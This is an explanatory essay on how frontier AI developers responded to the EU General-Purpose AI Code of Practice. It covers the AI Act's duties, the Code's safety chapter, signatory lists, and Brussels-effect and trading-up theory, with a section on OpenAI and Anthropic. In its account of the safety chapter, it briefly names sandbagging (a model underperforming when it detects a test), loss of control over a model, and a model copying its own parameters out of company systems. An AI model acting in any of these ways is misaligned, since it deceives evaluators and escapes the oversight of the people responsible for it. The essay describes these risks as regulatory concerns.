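# How frontier AI developers responded to the EU Code of Practice, and what it shows about trading up

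## What the EU Code of Practice asks and what signing it does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. The European Union published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, which is legally binding. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign.

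The split bears on what the political scientist David Vogel called trading up, or the California effect, in which trade leads firms and governments towards the stricter standard of a large market. If something like that is happening with AI, European rules will shape how developers test and secure their models everywhere. But each developer may instead accept the parts of the rules that suit it and avoid or contest the rest. The Code is an awkward test case because signing is voluntary, while the duties behind it bind developers whether or not they sign. What it shows about trading up therefore depends largely on exactly what the companies accepted or turned down.

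### The duties in the AI Act

The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, states that they apply wherever the company is based. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that there is also a numerical marker of 10^23 floating-point operations, which counts the arithmetic steps used to train the model.

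A stricter tier covers a smaller group of models, those with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale through everything built on the model. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026, makes "high-impact capabilities" the test and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. A developer may contest the presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also decide that a model below the threshold belongs in the tier. Once a model meets the capability test, its developer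 must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*.

The threshold may catch more models than the drafters of the Code had in mind. The independent experts who chaired the work on its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would carry the stricter duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. Their statement accompanies the full text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) put the number of models already above the threshold at about 33. They treat this as a mismatch between intended and actual scope, though the chairs' estimate was of companies, and one company can have several such models. The chairs urged the Commission to update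 the threshold or consider criteria other than computing power, but a year later the consolidated text still had 10^25.

The duties in the European Commission's *Article 53* apply to every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, and give firms that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

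The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four additional obligations for the stricter tier. The developer must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

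Those sentences are too general for an engineer to work from. As Soder and Prović explain, the EU wrote the Act broadly so that it would not go out of date, and would normally have left the detail to the European standards bodies. Those bodies take years, and the duties were due to start in August 2025, so the Code supplies that detail in the meantime. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting from July 2024. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. The participants included the companies the Code was meant for.

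### The three chapters

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. The transparency chapter centers on a standard form that developers use to document their models. The copyright chapter has five measures on matters such as copyright policies and web crawling. Soder and Prović point out that a developer who follows this chapter satisfies the AI Act but may still lose a case under copyright law.

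The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55, and only developers in the stricter tier need it. It is the longest of the three chapters, with ten commitments, and is easiest to understand by following one model towards release.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework lists the points during development at which the company will run quick checks on a model. It also sets risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must estimate when one of its models will first exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company reassesses the framework every twelve months,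 or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or staff aren't following it.

Before a model goes on the market, the signatory carries out a full risk assessment. It must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions. The company must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers evidence from outside the model (incident databases, expert interviews, forecasts), tests the model, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" instead of a number, which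 leaves room for judgement where an outsider would most like precision.

The chapter's requirements for testing are more exacting. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must guard against sandbagging, where a model underperforms because it detects a test. They also need access to versions of the model with few safeguards, and enough time to test them. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks.

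Some of those evaluators must come from outside the company and be financially and managerially independent of it. A signatory may skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. The chapter's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A signatory whose search fails may still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when making that decision.

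Outside scrutiny continues after the model goes on sale. Unless the model counts as no riskier than an earlier one, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct or, except in unusual cases, delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

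The company then compares the results with its own tiers, adds a safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk again. The Code does not set the acceptable level of risk. CSET acknowledges this limitation but still sees a benefit, because a company that has written down its limits in advance cannot quietly change them as a launch approaches. That is probably right, although a signatory can still revise its framework if it records the change and the reason.

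Signatories also set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers their defences are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders with the skill of about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. They must also include insiders, among them the AI model itself, which might copy its own parameters out of the company's systems. The goal must cover state intelligence services only if the company expects attacks from them. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is weaker than one anyone can already download, and it ends when a developer publishes its model's parameters.

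The company puts all this in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model reaches the market. A company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. In the report, the company must justify releasing the model and state what would undermine that justification. It must also include the evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by the outside evaluators. The company sends an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

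After releasing a model, a signatory is supposed to track serious incidents by watching media and police reports as well as its own channels. It should tell users and business customers how to report problems and inform the AI Office of incidents, with shorter deadlines for more serious harm. It should also investigate the causes and keep the records for at least five years.

One commitment covers who within a company's board and management oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who checks that the others are doing this properly. Much about this commitment was still open to interpretation when the companies signed, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) shows. The whole report is about how to interpret the commitment, and it includes a checklist.

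Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET regrets this because it weakens public scrutiny. It also makes the developers harder to compare, since the fullest evidence of what each one does is held by the AI Office under confidentiality rules.

Analysts disagree about how much the chapter demands beyond what developers were already doing. CSET judged in July 2025 that it went far beyond current industry practice, citing assessments in which most companies had not defined acceptable levels of risk and fewer than half reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism. Soder and Prović stress continuity, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar frameworks and that leading developers had made similar promises at the Seoul AI summit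 in 2024. In their view, the Code was designed more to give legal weight to emerging international norms than to export new European ones. The two accounts are compatible, because the practices in the chapter were familiar but the thoroughness and deadlines it required were new. Still, a company that already had a framework had less to change in order to sign than one that had none, so its signature is weaker evidence of European influence.

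### What a signature changes

To sign the Code, someone with authority to bind the company completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. There is no deadline, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's guidance (2025).

The Commission says that the Code neither creates nor extends obligations, and that signing only gives a developer a convenient way to prove that it meets the Act. Articles 53 and 55 let developers rely on a code of practice to do this until a European harmonised standard is available. The Commission confirmed on 1 August 2025 that this Code meets the requirements of both articles, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports.

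Under the AI Act, developers may rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. CSET describes this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", which would mean that regulators presume a company that follows the Code is complying with the law, but the Act attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, not to codes. Signatories largely get a promise from the Commission that it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. The Commission also expects to trust them more because they are open about their measures. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply the Code consistently.

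Under the Act, a developer that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. According to the guidance on signing, the developer must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about it at the start. The same applies to any chapter a developer does not sign, so xAI can use the Code to show that it meets its safety duties but has to find other means for transparency and copyright.

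The gap analysis matters because a company that rejects the Code will probably still have its own measures compared with it. Soder and Prović observe that the text shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act, and CSET expects it to indicate the depth and rigour that regulators will want from every company. A company that does not sign can use its own procedures instead of the Code's if it can show that they are adequate, but it still has the same duties under the Act and may well have more contact with the regulator.

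### The timetable

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for any general-purpose model that came onto the EU market from that day. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and so did its power to fine. The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

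Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rule in *Article 111* (Future of Life Institute). This includes OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three models the chairs named as examples of the strict tier when the Code came out.

During the first year, if signatories had not yet put every commitment into practice, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not accuse them of breaking the Code or the Act. A company that signed in the summer of 2025 was therefore taking on commitments that it could withdraw from at will and that nobody would enforce for twelve months. Signing is still some evidence of what a developer is prepared to do for the European market, but its conduct since August 2026 is better evidence.

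### Who signed

Kroet reported the first count on 1 August 2025 in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. A 4 August copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists exactly 26 full signatories and mentions xAI in a separate sentence. Along with the five large American developers, the full signatories included IBM, Cohere, France's Mistral AI, Germany's Aleph Alpha and a number of very small firms. TechInformed noted that they included no Chinese developer.

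A later version of the same page listed 28 signatories, after the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the French software company LINAGORA joined. That version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was archived in April 2026, though the text may be older. By 1 August 2026 the Commission listed 21, and in September it still listed the same 21, plus xAI for its one chapter.

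Eight names disappeared between the list of 28 and the list of 21: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One, AI Studio Delta, was added. The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. The eight may have withdrawn, as any signatory can. Or the AI Office may have removed them because the Code is for companies that develop general-purpose models or might do so in future, and several of the eight look unlikely to. Both explanations are guesses. The fall from 26 to 21 did not involve the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon appear in every version, xAI's partial signature did not change, and Meta never appears.

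This code is easy to confuse with a second EU code, the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content. The second code deals with Article 50 of the Act, which covers obligations such as labelling deepfakes and putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated images and text. Companies that develop or use AI systems can sign it. Its first list of signatories included more than 180 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That much larger number does not show how many developers accepted the commitments on dangerous capabilities and security.

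### What a signature leaves open

The safety chapter may also have effects outside Europe. CSET notes that developers have to apply it to the model itself, and that training a model above 10^25 operations costs so much that they are unlikely to make a separate one for each jurisdiction. Testing a model before a European launch, or securing its parameters, protects customers in other countries too.

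Other parts of the Code need not apply outside the EU. Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office, and no clause obliges them to send the reports to any other government. "The market" in the Act means the Union market, so a developer can keep a model out of Europe, or release it there later, while selling it elsewhere. Its safeguards, such as filters on what users may ask, can in principle differ between countries. Signing the Code shows how a company intends to meet its obligations inside the EU, but does not by itself show that the company applies the same rules elsewhere.

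## What trading up and the Brussels effect predict

A company that tests its models more thoroughly to sell them in Europe may or may not do the same for customers elsewhere. David Vogel studied the general problem in the 1990s, looking at products such as cars and rules on exhaust fumes.

### Why exporters adopt strict rules and then ask for them at home

California has a large car market and strict emissions limits. A manufacturer that wants to sell there has to meet the limits, and once it has designed a cleaner car, building that car for every state may cost less than keeping a second production line for dirtier ones. Vogel named this the California effect and argued that it also works between countries. Vogel and Kagan (2002) point out in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* that popular opinion tends to assume instead that global competition produces a "race to the bottom", in which countries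 weaken their rules to attract business.

Economies of scale explain why the exporter changes its cars and help explain why its own government might later change the law. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, reason that an exporter already building the cleaner car would save money if it could sell the same car at home. A strict domestic rule would also hurt its local competitors, which would have to pay to learn how to build such a car. So the exporter may lobby at home for the rule it had to accept abroad.

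German carmakers were in this position in the 1980s. They exported heavily to the United States, where emission limits were stricter, so they already made cars that could comply. Public alarm about acid rain had given the German government its own reason to seek tighter limits across the European Community, and the carmakers' exports considerably strengthened its support. The new limits gave German firms an advantage over some European rivals, at least for a while.

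A few case studies can't show how common this is, so Perkins and Neumayer studied a large sample of developing countries. Those that exported more cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves, as did those with more foreign investment in their car industries. This is only a correlation. Earlier statistical studies of trade and environmental rules had given mixed results, but they had mostly lumped all trade together, including trade with countries whose rules were lax.

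Emission limits are a favourable case for the theory because they are compulsory and apply to the product itself, so a government can keep out imports that fail them. Voluntary environmental codes also spread through trade, but Perkins and Neumayer cite research in which such codes typically made little or no difference to the environmental performance of the firms that joined. This is a good reason to give more weight to what the Code's signatories do than to how many there are.

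### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European version of the idea. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) identified the conditions under which EU rules spread around the world through markets, and *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) restated them in a shorter article. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies apply EU rules outside the EU even though no law there requires it. In the de jure Brussels effect, governments outside the EU adopt laws modelled on the EU's. Bradford observes that the de facto effect often occurs alone, as in privacy and food safety, where American law stayed the same while much of global business followed European rules.

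Companies don't have to like the rules for either form to occur. Bradford says they would often prefer different rules but adjust because losing the European market would cost them more than adjusting.

This is why market size matters. Bradford measures it by comparing what a company sells in the EU with what it sells at home or could sell in other countries. EU rules on scrapping old cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers adapted to them. The EU market is probably large enough to matter to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It would matter less to a developer so short of computing capacity that it could sell everything it has to customers elsewhere.

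Bradford's second condition is regulatory capacity, which covers expertise, resources and the power to punish or exclude companies that don't comply. Without enforcement, a large market has little influence. The AI Office has most of this capacity on paper, and *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) notes that the EU has hired legal and technical experts to strengthen the office. But the office's enforcement powers are still new, and developers know far more about their own models than any regulator does.

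The EU must also want strict rules, since companies that follow a single standard will follow the strictest one. When the Code appeared in July 2025, American law had no comparable duties for frontier models, although California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with similar ones. This condition only compares laws with each other. CSET disagreed with Soder and Prović about how the Code compares with what companies already do, which the condition leaves out.

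Bradford's fourth condition is that the rules must apply to an inelastic target, meaning something that can't easily move away. A tax on financial trades may send the trading to another city, but consumers stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to them has to follow the rules of the place where they live. This holds fairly well for AI models, because a developer can't escape the Act by moving its head office. However, it can make its European customers wait for a new model.

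The four conditions so far only get companies to obey European rules in Europe. Whether the rules go any further depends on non-divisibility, which means that making separate versions for separate markets is impossible or costs more than one version for all. Bradford describes three reasons for it:

- Economic: Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply with EU chemicals law, wherever it sold the product.
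- Legal: when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal died everywhere, although the American authorities had cleared it. Two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another.
- Technical: Google found it hard to isolate the data it collected in Europe, so it adjusted its operations worldwide.

Where a company can cheaply make separate versions of its product for different markets, it follows EU rules only in Europe. Bradford's examples include DVDs, which film distributors lock to particular regions, and cars, because manufacturers now meet different emission limits with different technologies. The car example is a problem for the original argument. Technical barriers to splitting a product may not last, because a company that finds a rule expensive has a reason to invent a way around them.

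For frontier models, the condition holds for training and for the security of the parameters, but not for reports, filters or release dates. Testing falls in between, because the results also apply to the model a developer sells in America, but the Code can't make the developer act on them there. A developer can also write a licence that excludes European users, as Meta has done for some models.

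### Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast

Three years before the Code, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tried to predict which parts of the AI Act would spread. They reduced the theory to two decisions a company makes when it faces a new EU rule: whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make two versions. A de facto Brussels effect occurs only if the company stays and sells the compliant product everywhere.

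Siegmann and Anderljung's five factors are close to Bradford's: favourable market properties, strict rules, regulatory capacity, inelasticity inside and outside the EU, and the cost of differentiation (offering a different product in the EU than elsewhere). They also add some points that matter for AI. One is that if a few multinational firms dominate a market, they can all move to the stricter standard together without losing business to a laxer rival. They suggest that this may have happened with the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide. That code is a closer precedent for the General-Purpose AI Code than emission limits are, because it was also voluntary.

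They also ask how customers outside Europe will react. Compliance spreads more easily if those customers see it as a sign of quality, or at least don't mind it. They also treat companies as partly mobile, since a company may launch elsewhere first and take on the European costs later.

A company that has decided to stay in the EU sells the compliant product elsewhere if

*R*₁ − *V*₁ > *R*₂ − *V*₂ − *F* − *D*

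The left side is the company's profit outside the EU from the compliant product, which is revenue (*R*₁) minus the running cost of following EU rules there (*V*₁). The right side is its profit there from a separate product, which is revenue (*R*₂) minus the running and fixed costs of meeting other countries' rules (*V*₂ and *F*) and minus the cost of maintaining two products (*D*). Neither side includes the fixed cost of complying with the EU rule, because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe.

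Companies are likely to follow EU rules worldwide when compliance is expensive to set up but cheap to extend. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of a risk management system, which a company will often apply worldwide once it has one. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year, which is very little for a developer of frontier models. Content moderation is more expensive to extend because, as long as people do the work, applying a stricter standard to more users means hiring more moderators. Facebook reportedly had between 15,000 and 35,000 of them.

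The cost of maintaining two products depends on how early in development they have to diverge, or "fork". When Europe tightened its rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. This fork came late, so it cost little. A rule about training data could require an early fork, with two separate training runs, which would give a company a strong reason to train only the compliant model.

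Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act. They thought the de facto form particularly likely for large American technology companies whose systems the Act would class as "high-risk", such as some software for managing workers. They thought the Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread beyond the EU.

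Their forecast for foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models, was more conditional. The Commission's original proposal had no specific duties for them, and the EU's governments were still discussing whether to add some. Siegmann and Anderljung judged a de facto effect likely for some of these models, depending on whether the Act came to cover them, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance required early forking. The Act now covers these models. Early forking is still the difficult condition, because much of the Code concerns what a developer does with a finished model. They also thought it plausible that some widely available models already met many of the high-risk requirements. If so, a company could comply worldwide without having changed anything because of Europe.

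Siegmann and Anderljung thought US states were much more likely than the federal government to copy the Act, and named California as the most plausible place. They describe several ways a law can spread. For instance, a government may copy it as a good blueprint, or the EU may promote it in international bodies. Vogel's route, in which companies that already comply lobby for the rule at home, is common for American and Californian rules. For EU rules, Siegmann and Anderljung found only one demonstrated case, an environmental management and auditing scheme, which is weak evidence that AI developers will campaign for the Code in Washington or Sacramento.

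The Brussels effect was only partial even in its best-known success, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This EU privacy law gives people the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study in which 58% of popular websites offered both rights to Americans.

### Reasons to expect less

Engler made a more modest forecast the same year in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, distinguishing AI built into international platforms from AI built for one place or client. LinkedIn's recommendation systems learn from users all over the world, so the company can't easily separate out a European part and apply European rules only to that. A firm that builds hiring software makes many separate models for different jobs and regions, and it can follow the Act only for the European ones. Code is easier to vary by region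 than a factory's conveyor belts, which are expensive to duplicate. Engler expects such a firm to keep inexpensive practices everywhere, such as logging what its systems do, and to skip expensive ones, such as human oversight, where no regulator will check.

Engler's analysis predates the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, so it applies to them only by analogy. The model itself is like the platform, because the same parameters serve everyone. Many of the safeguards and most of the paperwork around the model are more like the hiring software.

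Forecasts differ on whether simple disclosures, such as a notice that a customer is talking to a chatbot, will spread beyond the EU. Engler expects them to spread to most websites because adding a notice is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung are less sure, because showing the notice only to Europeans is trivial too. They expect the notices to spread if customers come to see disclosure as honest. Their reasoning seems sounder, since a low compliance cost is little evidence that a practice will spread until it is compared with the cost of maintaining a separate version for Europe.

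One of Almada's two doubts about the Brussels effect is that obstacles may keep the Act from spreading. In work with Anca Radu, Almada argued that the Act is not necessarily stricter than laws elsewhere, because the EU has limited power to legislate on fundamental rights. A company that follows the Act might therefore still fall short of another country's law, and Bradford's strictness condition would not hold. Many countries also lack the expertise to copy the Act's more technical parts.

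Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes a further consequence of Almada and Radu's argument. They consider the tools of product safety law, which the Act uses, too limited to protect fundamental rights. If the Act became the global standard, it would spread that weakness. This matters most for uses of AI that affect people's rights, such as hiring or policing, and probably less for the Code's safety chapter, which deals with attacks and loss of control, dangers closer to those that product safety law was made for.

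Almada's other reason for doubt is that companies and governments may actively resist EU rules. Companies that could spread the rules through lobbying may instead use their influence against them, if they find the rules too cumbersome or can avoid them by splitting their products. Governments that want their own digital policy may also deliberately avoid following the EU.

Crum offers a different theory, experimentalist governance, from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It applies when several jurisdictions face the same problem, none can set the rules for all, and nobody is certain what works. Each jurisdiction tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems useful. Crum treats this and the Brussels effect as points on a spectrum, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily refute the other.

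Crum argues that privacy rules could build on a long legal tradition, while the risks of AI are much less certain. Companies may also want regulation because it helps customers trust their products. Crum expects the AI market to be more fragmented than the market for internet platforms, since customers can swap one model for another and developers can adapt applications to each country.

This last point is stronger for applications than for the Code, whose duties concern the underlying models. A company can sell a French version of a medical app without anyone training a separate French frontier model.

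Crum's reading of the Act fits the Code better. On this reading, the Act mostly lays down procedures, leaves the standards for later, and has regulators, companies and outside experts work out codes of practice together, with the companies drawing on what they have learned in other markets. The companies' part in drafting the Code supports this reading. If Crum is right, influence runs in both directions, and an American law that resembles the Code may not be a copy of it. Siegmann and Anderljung also warn that governments may adopt similar rules simply because they face the same problem, so resemblance is weak evidence of a de jure effect.

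### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a firm earns 100 from the EU before paying for a new rule. Applying the rule to its product worldwide would cost 30, including any sales it loses elsewhere. Making a separate EU version would cost 50. If it left the EU, it would lose the 100 and avoid both costs. Each row of the table changes the costs and shows what the firm has left under each choice.

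| Costs | Comply worldwide | Separate EU version | Leave the EU | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide 30, separate 50 | 70 | 50 | 0 | Complies worldwide |
| Worldwide 30, separate 20 | 70 | 80 | 0 | Splits its product |
| Worldwide 130, separate 110 | −30 | −10 | 0 | Leaves |

The rule and the European market could be the same in the first two rows. Only the cost of a separate version differs, perhaps because an engineer found a way to meet the rule with a filter instead of a new training run. In the third row, the rule costs more than the market is worth however the firm complies, so the firm leaves. With the original costs of 30 and 50, it would also leave a smaller market where it earned only 25.

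The example assumes that the firm obeys the rule if it stays. If the firm expects weak enforcement to cost it only 10 in fines and trouble, it can stay, not comply, and keep 90, which is better than any other choice in the first two rows. Siegmann and Anderljung also argue that companies that can ignore a rule in Europe have no reason to apply it abroad.

A rule that companies cannot confine to Europe reaches further, and for the same reason they have more to gain by resisting it. In the first row, the rule costs the firm 30, so the firm would pay up to 30 to stop it. If complying worldwide cost 90 and a separate version were impossible, the firm would still comply everywhere, which is a perfect Brussels effect, but it would keep only 10 and would pay up to 90 to be rid of the rule. If it could make a separate version for 5, the rule would cost it only 5, and it would have little reason to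 lobby against it.

This makes strong opposition hard to interpret. A company may fight a European rule because it expects to have to follow it everywhere. Once it has paid to comply, it may even support a similar law at home, since that law would cost it little and might burden its competitors. But a firm that splits its product has a reason to oppose a matching law at home even while it complies in Europe. In the second row, the firm pays 20, and a matching law would force it to spend 30.

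### What each theory leads one to expect

If trading up is at work on frontier models, four things should be true:

1. Every developer that sells general-purpose models in the EU meets the Act's duties, whether or not it signed the Code. Refusing to sign is evidence against trading up only if the company also breaks the law or keeps its models out of Europe.
2. Signatories use the same practices outside the EU. A company that releases a model in America first, for example, completes the Code's risk assessment before the American release.
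3. Rules that affect training, or the model itself, travel further than rules about documents. Protection of the parameters should reach everyone, while Model Reports may go only to the AI Office. Documentation for customers is an intermediate case, because Siegmann and Anderljung expect companies to share it widely once they have written it.
4. Companies that comply support similar law at home, or at least stop opposing it.

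Selective compliance, in which companies accept only the parts of a standard that suit them, would lead one to expect three other things:

5. Companies sign up to what they already do, and their practices change little afterwards.
6. They refuse the chapters that would cost them most. The costs vary between companies, so the refusals should too.
7. They split their products where they can, with a different version, licence or release date for the EU.

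Some of the most visible facts fit both lists. A developer that already had a safety framework might sign the full code to adapt to a large market, or because the code describes what it already does. If that developer tests its models the same way for every country, the second prediction appears to come true, but the EU may not be the reason. A partial signature looks selective, but the company must still meet the remaining duties by other means, and if it does, the first prediction also holds.

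Support for American laws is ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. A company might back a state law because it already complies with the Code and wants its rivals to do the same, as Vogel would expect. It might also back the law because the law requires no more than the company was already doing before the Code, or because the company hopes to prevent a stricter one. Evidence of self-interest doesn't distinguish the theories, since both assume it. A late European launch may also have other causes, such as a different EU law.

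More useful evidence of trading up would be a burdensome practice that a company adopted after July 2025 and now applies to customers outside Europe. It would be hard to explain as selective compliance, particularly if the company had opposed it during the drafting. A safeguard or test that a company uses for its European release but omits elsewhere would be evidence against trading up. Finding either requires knowing what each developer did before the Code as well as what it does now.

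## OpenAI and Anthropic: full signature

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had published safety frameworks well before the Code existed. Since signing, each has written a second framework specifically for regulators. Comparing the two gives some idea of what the Code added.

### The two announcements

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, the day after the Code came out, that it intended to sign. It was the second leading developer to commit, after France's Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its one condition was that the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, approve the Code as it stood.

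OpenAI's announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, is mostly about business. OpenAI wrote that EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. It also launched a European programme of data centres, school projects, government partnerships and start-up funds. It complained that regulation had too often been the focus of attention in Europe, and asked for simpler compliance for small companies. Its comments on the Code itself were mainly that signing "reinforces" safety measures it had already pioneered, and that its own work had informed the drafting.

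Anthropic followed on 21 July, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic wrote that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, which the company had long championed, and that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. Its main concern was flexibility, because it had revised its own policy several times as it learned from experience and the industry was still working out how to assess some of the risks the Code covers. It wanted bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it had helped to found, to develop common standards.

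Neither company named a practice it would have to change. Neither mentioned the practical advantages of signing, although *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI's remark about its top markets comes closest to the motive in Bradford's theory, the cost of losing the European market. But that cost explains only why a company would obey the Act. Signing the Code as well makes most sense for a company that expects the Code to be the cheapest way to comply.

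### What they did before July 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. In May 2025, two months before the Code was published, it activated the third level for some of its models. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block material on chemical and biological weapons. That month's revision of the policy also clarified which attackers Anthropic's security had to withstand. The Code's signatories commit to doing much the same under its Security Goal.

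OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which it introduced in 2023 and revised in April 2025. In a February 2025 account for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said it could continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards scored "high" or lower. One team forecast and measured dangerous capabilities, while others worked on making models reliable or monitored how customers used them. OpenAI also published a system card with each major release, describing what the model could do and which risks the company had tested for. Through its Red Teaming Network, it brought in outside experts to try to make its models misbehave.

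Both companies therefore already defined dangerous capabilities, tested for them and added safeguards, which are the Code's basic steps. In a talk for FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, Siméon Campos described the Code's frameworks as the companies' existing policies under another name, and its Model Reports as "basically system cards" that go to the AI Office (*The EU Code of Practice*). His description fits these two companies' starting point fairly well, but it understates the Code's demands on timing and outside evaluation.

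OpenAI and Anthropic did not quickly rewrite their frameworks after signing. When the Future of Life Institute compared the Code with company frameworks in November 2025, it was still using Anthropic's version from May and OpenAI's from April.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its first new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 in response to SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The law was due to take effect on 1 January and required developers to publish a framework. Anthropic said its framework would serve for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what the company considered best practice. The announcement did not mention Europe. Two months later, in a post on a new version of that policy, Anthropic (2026) listed the EU's codes alongside the laws of California and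 New York as requirements that it meets through public documents, including the compliance framework.

The framework sets capability tiers for each risk and covers safeguards, protection of model parameters and incident response. Anthropic described much of it as an evolution of what it had done for years.

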